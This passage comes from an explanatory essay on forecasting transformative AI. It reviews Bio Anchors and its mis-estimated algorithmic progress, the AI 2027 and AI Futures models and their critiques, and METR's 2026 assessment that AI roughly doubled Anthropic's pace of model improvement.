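Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and spending to grow more slowly after that, up to about 1% of the largest economy's output. For each year, the model's probability is the share of the requirement distribution below the affordable amount of compute. This probability was about 8% for 2030, 17% for 2036 and 50% for 2052.

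These are probabilities that the computation will be affordable, not that transformative AI will exist. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Cotra thought that her model overstated the chance of transformative AI by 2030, understated it for 2100, and was about right for 2050. That makes sense if developers who can afford the computation still need years to collect data and set up the training, and if by 2100 they will have had time to find a cheaper way to build it.

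### Why Cotra moved from 2050 to 2040

In her 2022 post, Cotra attributed the change partly to a lower bar for transformative AI. In the report, she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research and engineering, because that would speed up AI progress many times over and the remaining abilities would follow. She had also assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which would probably take long-horizon training. By 2022 she thought the model might not need to learn that efficiently. Both changes moved weight towards the short-horizon row of the table, where the requirement is about 3,000 times smaller than in the medium-horizon row.

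Another reason was that Cotra now expected early AI systems to attract investment and help researchers, so spending would grow and algorithms would improve faster in the years before transformative AI. The 2020 model had assumed that AI wouldn't affect either rate. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and she corrected that mistake.

A critic could check the price of computation, but not whether automating machine learning research is enough or whether short-horizon training will be sufficient. Most of the ten-year shift therefore rested on judgement, as did the original median. The model still helped by showing which judgements had changed.

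One reader asked whether she still assumed that better algorithms halved the compute requirement only every two and a half years. He had heard that newer data pointed to one year. The error in that assumption turned out to be the largest anyone has yet been able to measure.

### One input that was wrong

Scott Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compares the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, with Epoch AI's estimates of the actual rates. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they did not allow for companies training their models for longer, and their assumptions about algorithmic progress were far off.

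| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The gap compounds. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, and a 200% improvement makes them 243 times as efficient. The second figure is 65 times the first, an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude from one input. Physical computation, which includes the longer training runs that the forecasts left out, adds an error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the total error.

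Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. By 2019, matching the 2012 classifier AlexNet took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose slower rates of improvement, reasoning that the classifiers' designers could aim directly at a well-defined test, while nobody can do that for a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

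If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have expected a 13-fold gain in five years. On a logarithmic scale, that closes less than a third of the gap between 3.7 and 243, so a careful reader of the evidence available in 2020 would still have fallen well short. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had long been easy.

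Cotra's median requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in effective compute. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would cover that distance in about 22 years, by 2042, while a factor of 10.7 would take less than 12 years and give a date of 2032. Cotra's median was a decade later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after the 2020s.

Scott Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", and plays down the strange biological comparisons. He says that the high and low ones cancel out, and that the choice between training horizons hardly matters next to twelve orders of magnitude. His warning about parameters is fair, but his claim about horizons doesn't fit Cotra's numbers. Her short-horizon and long-horizon estimates are seven orders of magnitude apart, or more than 12 years at the growth she assumed.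 One reader of the original report calculated that moving 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it would make the median about ten years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that, at the time, he changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he believed and got a median of about 2030.

So at least two corrections could move a forecast from 2052 to about 2030. Alexander can now use five years of data to show that the growth rate was wrong, but the requirement will remain unknown until somebody trains the system.

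The same problem affects his favourable verdict on the method. Davidson's version, published in 2023, lets AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into it, the median fell to 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". But matching current opinion doesn't show that the date is right, and some people formed that opinion with the help of Bio Anchors. Better evidence for the method is that AI improved as computation grew, without the new paradigm that critics such as Yudkowsky had expected to make the calculation irrelevant.

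Karnofsky had defended the model for a more modest use, setting limits on a reasonable forecast, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, including that it treats computation as the only serious obstacle. He had little sympathy with anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 10% or above 50%. Kokotajlo, who expects AI to match top experts well before 2036, is almost certainly above that upper limit, as are many others. The limits were too narrow partly because Cotra had entered important growth rates as single numbers, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out well before the retrospective. If she had entered a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates more than the small probability they got.

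### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the length they thought such a coder would need. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and then added time for each gap they saw between those problems and real work. Both methods assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

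In June 2025 titotal published a long critique, largely about the shape of the curve in the first method. If horizons grow exponentially, each doubling takes the same time. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, even before counting help from AI in research. They reasoned that some extensions should be easier than others. An AI that can do a 100-year project probably has nearly every skill it needs for a 1,000-year one, which isn't true of an AI that has only just managed a one-day project.

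They modelled this by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Suppose the first takes four months. The total for all the doublings, including the first, can then never exceed:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The following table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 1,000 hours.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
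|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 months | 26 months |
| 1 second | 87 months | 36 months |

In the right-hand column, making today's AI 3,600 times less capable delays the result by only ten months. The choice of this curve therefore affects the date much more than the measurement does. This was one of titotal's most damaging points, because the method's main attraction was that it started from a measurement.

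The data couldn't justify that choice either. METR had measured few models, and titotal drew six different curves through the same data, each based on a different account of the future. He also complained that the forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and then replaced its result with their own judgement.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They admitted that a graph they had circulated didn't show a typical run of their model, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the forecast. They defended using judgement to adjust the results. For example, Lifland thought it made no sense to fit a RE-Bench curve that levelled off at a score of 0.5 when METR's reference solutions scored 1.0.

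Lifland also maintained that the main conclusion still held. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the other inputs would still put the chance above 10%. He called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. At first he didn't expect the critique to move his median much, but he later added a note that it might. By November his median for AI that matches top experts had moved four years later.

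Since the critique, horizons have doubled faster than METR's long-run trend implied. This supports the forecasters on speed, but gives almost no support for the shape of their curve. A change from seven months per doubling to four could be a single shift to a new constant rate. Only doubling times that keep getting shorter would favour their curve over an ordinary exponential.

### The AI Futures Model

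In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. As in Bio Anchors, the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches a required amount, but the forecasters set that amount from METR's time horizons instead of from brains and genomes.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
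|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | not given | not given | January 2029 |

For the April revision, Kokotajlo and colleagues added new models to the data and shortened their estimates of the present doubling time. Kokotajlo's fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

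A simple extrapolation shows what each change is worth. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 months |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, less than the 25 in this example, but his model isn't a straight extrapolation.

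METR's data support the first change. The second rests on Kokotajlo's impression of one model, Opus 4.6, which had already raised the measured horizon. If he was impressed only because it could do longer tasks, he counted the same evidence twice. Lowering the requirement was right if the model was more useful than he expected from its measured horizon. Either way, an outsider who doesn't share his impression can add the six months back.

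By August the project was openly dissatisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether a finite one does, and that different opinions about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. The project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, its favourite, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at these companies.

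The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. The quantity that grows is uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20:

waiting time = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

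| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 (the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey) | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 (the top of METR's measured range) | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
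| Uplift minus one doubles every 10 months | early 2030 |

The choice of target now moves the date by only four months. Forecasters who use time horizons have chosen targets from one month of work to three years, a range that moves the date by more than 20 months at four months per doubling. But the present level is now much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, which would delay the Automated Coder until spring 2030. This is still an improvement, because researchers can get better measurements of present uplift but can't measure today which time horizon will be enough.

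All the methods gave similar dates. The project found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods use the same model except for how they set the required effective compute. The same three people also chose the inputs for each method and could see what dates their choices produced.

The project also compared events with the scenario itself. In April it judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as *AI 2027*, and in August it revised this to 70–90%. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches superhuman coders in March 2027. At 70–90% of that pace, they would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028.

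The people who built the model still disagree about dates, even though they share it. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they technically could. Halstead's date for the same confidence was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070.

### Whether the intuition comes first

When people get such different dates from one model, a sceptic may suspect that they chose the dates first. One reader of Lifland's reply to titotal said that if a curve is very sensitive to its inputs, and its makers pick the inputs that feel right, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". The same reader gave some weight to the forecasters' intuitions because the forecasters had a good record, but thought that people had taken the graphs for something more objective. Lifland accepted that the forecasters hadn't prominently explained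 how much they relied on judgement.

The argument resumed in December 2025 with the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his view that bad timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. His main example was Bio Anchors. In the comments, he said that it is better for people to admit they don't know than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff".

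In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the fullest defence of Cotra's model comes from a researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He called compute-based forecasting "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches", but conceded that its central claim was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". The model assumes that the gap between what evolution builds and what engineers build is roughly the same for brains as for other things, and the main support for this was an eight-page document. He would trust the assumption more if somebody compared a larger number of natural and artificial devices and checked whether the gap was also constant in 1950 and 2000.

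Another commenter doubted that the best available argument deserves much weight if it is still crazy. In the commenter's view, a model like Bio Anchors describes one unlikely hypothesis in detail, and adding an unlikely hypothesis to a forecast should barely change it. The researcher answered that people who start with hardly any opinion can learn a lot even from an error-prone argument if it has some connection to reality. In 2020 most people acted as if AGI was very far away, and he thought Open Philanthropy had been right to act on the chance that it wasn't.

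He also explained the late median differently from Alexander. He thought Cotra's main mistake was leaving out the acceleration that AI causes before it becomes transformative. The figures for 2020 to 2025 support Alexander's explanation, because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed while AI was still doing little of the research.

Kokotajlo used Cotra's spreadsheet to get a median of 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, the forecaster shouldn't say openly that he starts from an intuition and then looks for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo didn't think he had worked in that order. He remembered "playing around with the model" and finding that his intuitions shifted as a result, though he said it was hard to be sure. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, said that intuition still had a central role in his own forecasts,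 and promised to say so more loudly in future.

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both accept that judgement supplies many of the inputs. They disagree about whether the calculation ever changes the judgement, and there is some evidence that it does. Lifland reported in 2025 that the *AI 2027* modelling had moved his dates earlier and then later, and that it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028. A model used only to justify a belief in early arrival would be unlikely to move their dates later, although these are their own accounts of why they changed their minds.

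If Kokotajlo would have adjusted any spreadsheet until it agreed with him, it was just as likely to output 2030 whether AGI was near or far, so that output should not change anyone's mind. A listener can still learn from the reasons for each input. Because Cotra published a halving time for every row of her table, and not only a median of 2050, Crox could later compare her growth rates with the observed ones and identify the one that was wrong.

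## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Trend lines and models both go wrong if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose transformative AI is six years away at the old pace of progress. If AI doubles that pace once, the wait falls to three years. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, the wait falls to about 19 months. No benchmark score can shorten a forecast this much, because a score measures only how far AI has come. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

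People who use AI at work can badly misjudge its effect on their speed, as a 2025 METR experiment showed. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers and collected 246 tasks from open-source projects the programmers knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by 20%. Their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8).

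That trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about current AI. When METR tried to update the result, developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it, as a control group must (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the measured gain will be too small. Time on task had also become harder to measure, because developers would start an agent and then turn to another job. METR believes that AI now makes programmers faster, but it can't reliably measure by how much with this design.

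### From faster programmers to faster progress

Even a correct measurement of one person's uplift wouldn't show how much faster AI is improving. A researcher might spend half her time programming and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes her programming ten times as fast, ten hours of work take five and a half, so her uplift is about 1.8. Even if programming took no time, her uplift would be only 2.

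Her company's progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose that with a fixed supply of chips, the pace of research rises with the square root of how much researchers get done. If they get 1.8 times as much done, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the improvement in AI models used to come from research and half from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up. Overall progress is then only 1.17 times as fast, even though programming is ten times as fast.

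In the same example, for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, research has to go 2.4 times as fast, which requires an uplift of nearly 6 for researchers. Help with programming can't provide that, because the uplift from it can't exceed 2. The square root and the even splits are only illustrations, but they show why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress much more significant than employees who are 1.7 times as productive.

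Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' uplift from the amount of code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had given researchers an uplift of more than 2. An uplift of that size would follow if research output were the geometric mean of code and everything else, since eight times the code would then give √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

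A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's post pointed out that a strict bottleneck gives a different result. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, a researcher who used to split her time evenly between the two can at most double her useful code output. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code adds little. The second explanation fits the experience of another commenter, who could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

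### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

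Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and headcount, data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

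Outsiders couldn't have found this in public data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that with data from public models alone, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called that figure substantially uncertain. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

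Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives some of the reasoning behind the 80%. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The speed-up seems to have begun in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to program alone for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. One researcher said they found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

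The timing is suggestive but also fits other explanations. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, AI ability began improving faster on several measures in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. A new training method caused that acceleration, or at least coincided with it, when AI was doing very little AI research. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

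Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

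An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would only reduce 12 to 8. A worse problem is that people now do work they would never have attempted without AI. Someone who now runs ten experiments instead of one may call herself ten times as productive, even if nine weren't worth running.

METR has been just as sceptical of a survey with the opposite result. Anthropic used that survey in February to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. In its review that May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion on the basis of other evidence.

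### What Anthropic had said

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising towards METR's for weeks. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, gave at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Adding newer unreleased models brought METR's estimate to 1.9. A reader who believed Anthropic's documents would have learned little from that last increase.

The wording of Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, mattered more. In it, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a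 factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, uses it as a threshold for stronger precautions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses the threshold when two conditions are met. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup is due to AI rather than to more computation or some other input.

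METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the full assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. According to Rodriguez, a later filing also said the threshold had been met.

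In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised the company's own analysis of its pace within weeks.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

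That date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Both dates could be far too early if Claude took over the easiest work first. A project that Claude leads also still has a human supervisor. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone requires that a company would rather do without its researchers altogether, which takes much more trust in the AI.

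### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The group named METR's report as their biggest single reason.

Their model had given it a low probability. In forecasts less than three months old, even Kokotajlo's version gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The scenario *AI 2027* reaches that level five months later. They then estimated a date for the SAR in several ways.

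| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | some time in 2027 |
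| Keep only the runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

These six results are not independent, because they rely mostly on data from Anthropic, and several start from METR's estimate or from the employee reports that METR considered very weak.

The calculation in the last row also assumes that the 1.7 is correct. It discards more than 96% of the model's runs, and the remaining runs are unusual in other ways. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI mostly sped them up as an assistant. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2, the predicted dates moved later. They published quickly, called their search for the model's mistake highly preliminary, and reached no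 firm conclusion.

A forecaster who had trusted the model's 4% now has to decide how much to believe each of two claims that are hard to reconcile. Suppose METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. The table shows her new probability that the speed-up is real, for different starting probabilities and different estimates of how often METR would report a doubling if it were not.

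| Her probability before the report | METR would report it wrongly 10% of the time | METR would report it wrongly 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23% | 59% |
| 15% | 55% | 86% |

She had good reason to start nearer 15% than 4%. The 4% depends on the model being right, and models of this kind have been badly wrong before because of a single input. The 4% also dates from August, before Anthropic published its figures of 1.5 and 1.7.

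To get a date, she also has to judge how likely a SAR in 2027 is with and without the speed-up. If she puts it at 50% when the speed-up is real and 8% when it isn't, her overall chance, using the table, is between 17% and 44%, up from 10% to 14% before the report. This is a large update, but it doesn't reach "likely". To get there, she would have to be nearly sure of METR's finding and also think that a speed-up of this size usually leads to a SAR within about a year.

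Others who changed their minds reached different forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report had greatly raised his probability of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. Their surprise suggests that they had discounted the company's own claims, which was reasonable before anyone independent had checked them.

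Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. They all reacted to the same report, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments on her post about it.

### Whether the speed-up is real

Rodriguez reports that Ord accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If he allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its own contribution would be a speedup of about 1.3 times, which is no more than the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Shlegeris answers that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. If Ord and Shlegeris are both right, nearly all of the surprise comes from evidence that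 the public can't see.

METR reran its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Rodriguez says that almost every version still gave roughly a doubling, while Bot Mutiny gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025, in which case some of the acceleration is only catching up. For example, a company that gains 10 points one year and 20 the next has doubled its pace, but if its rivals were already gaining 14 a year, its new pace is only about 1.4 times theirs. METR also suggested that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

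All these figures come from tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI raised the same concern about the acceleration of 2024, warning that it may not have extended to work that is harder to check. Rodriguez points out that the index can also miss real gains, since AI's mathematics scores are rising hardly any faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

OpenAI offers a rough comparison with Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, summarises a report OpenAI published in November. According to the report, its researchers' use of AI had grown by about 900% since July and their code output had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if there had been a doubling at Anthropic, there should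 be clearer signs of a similar speedup at OpenAI.

Chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, but AI could still speed up research by helping researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one, which weakens this objection. The flat line is what one would expect if computing power had become the bottleneck. It is therefore some evidence against a large acceleration at OpenAI, though it doesn't measure how useful each experiment was.

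Ramez Naam raises a similar doubt by comparing real work at AI companies with METR's trend. In his comparison, agents at OpenAI had become only slightly more reliable on short tasks. Their unreliability is a serious obstacle to replacing researchers, but it matters less for the kind of speed-up METR describes, because a person who tries ten ideas with an agent can discard nine.

### Whether it will continue

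METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computation or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that assessment, because its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tended to draw together. He took the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI was already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He took it as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the supply of chips stays fixed.

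An explosion needs a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson now thinks better AI adds much more labour than he had believed, but he is less sure that labour will keep helping without more chips. A doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, including some that economists have defended, but chips could still become a limit later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour cannot replace.

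Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly further gains become harder. Suppose the first doubling of research speed took a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, a laboratory working at double speed finishes the second in nine months and the third in less than seven. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and later ones take even longer. Observing one doubling at one company isn't enough to tell which case applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on METR's research site, discusses a paper that models this question.

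Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI caused it must believe that improving AI has become easier for some other reason, which would also bring the date closer. The argument doesn't work against Ord, though, because a jump from one large training run needn't happen again.

### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been redacted and that its findings depended on it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

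Outsiders therefore have to judge how credible METR is. According to Zvi, most of its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't seem to reflect a belief they already held. METR relies on donations, though it needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work. It had also contradicted Anthropic in print over both the staff survey and the August report.

Anthropic's interests are less clear. Fast progress may please investors before a stock market listing, but the company must take costly precautions if it crosses its own threshold. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. If his description is accurate, the redactions mainly hid what was working, which would make the public case look weaker than the full one. This fits METR's remark that the redacted evidence made it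 take the doubling more seriously.

An outsider can reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason, since evidence from METR, from Anthropic and from Tadepalli's check of public data all supports this. The 80% figure deserves much less confidence, because it was a guess even for people who had seen the evidence, and nobody else can test it. Zvi would like Congress to obtain the full report, so that more people could examine the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

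The next models will provide a partial test. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's scores should rise between October 2026 and April 2027 by as much as they would have in about 11 months at the old rate. On Ord's reading, and without another jump, they should rise by about eight months' worth. If the acceleration is compounding, they should rise by more than 11. Anthropic may hold back its best models for months, and a three-month difference is hard to detect from a handful of releases, so public scores probably won't be enough to distinguish these possibilities until well into 2027.

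## Revenue, employment and financial markets as evidence

Outsiders can find out roughly what customers pay for AI, how many people work in each occupation and what bonds cost, even though they can't inspect the evidence that Anthropic redacted. These measures don't depend on anyone's choice of test problems, but they respond to AI at different times. Customers pay for an ability only once it exists, and employment changes later still. Bond prices can move years in advance if investors expect a change.

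| Measure | If transformative AI is about five years away | If it is decades away | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Multiplies every year until it is a visible share of world output | Slows once AI has taken on the work it does well | Follows capability |
| Business use and output | Finished output rises as AI takes over more steps | Use spreads, but the remaining human steps limit output | Follows capability, often by years |
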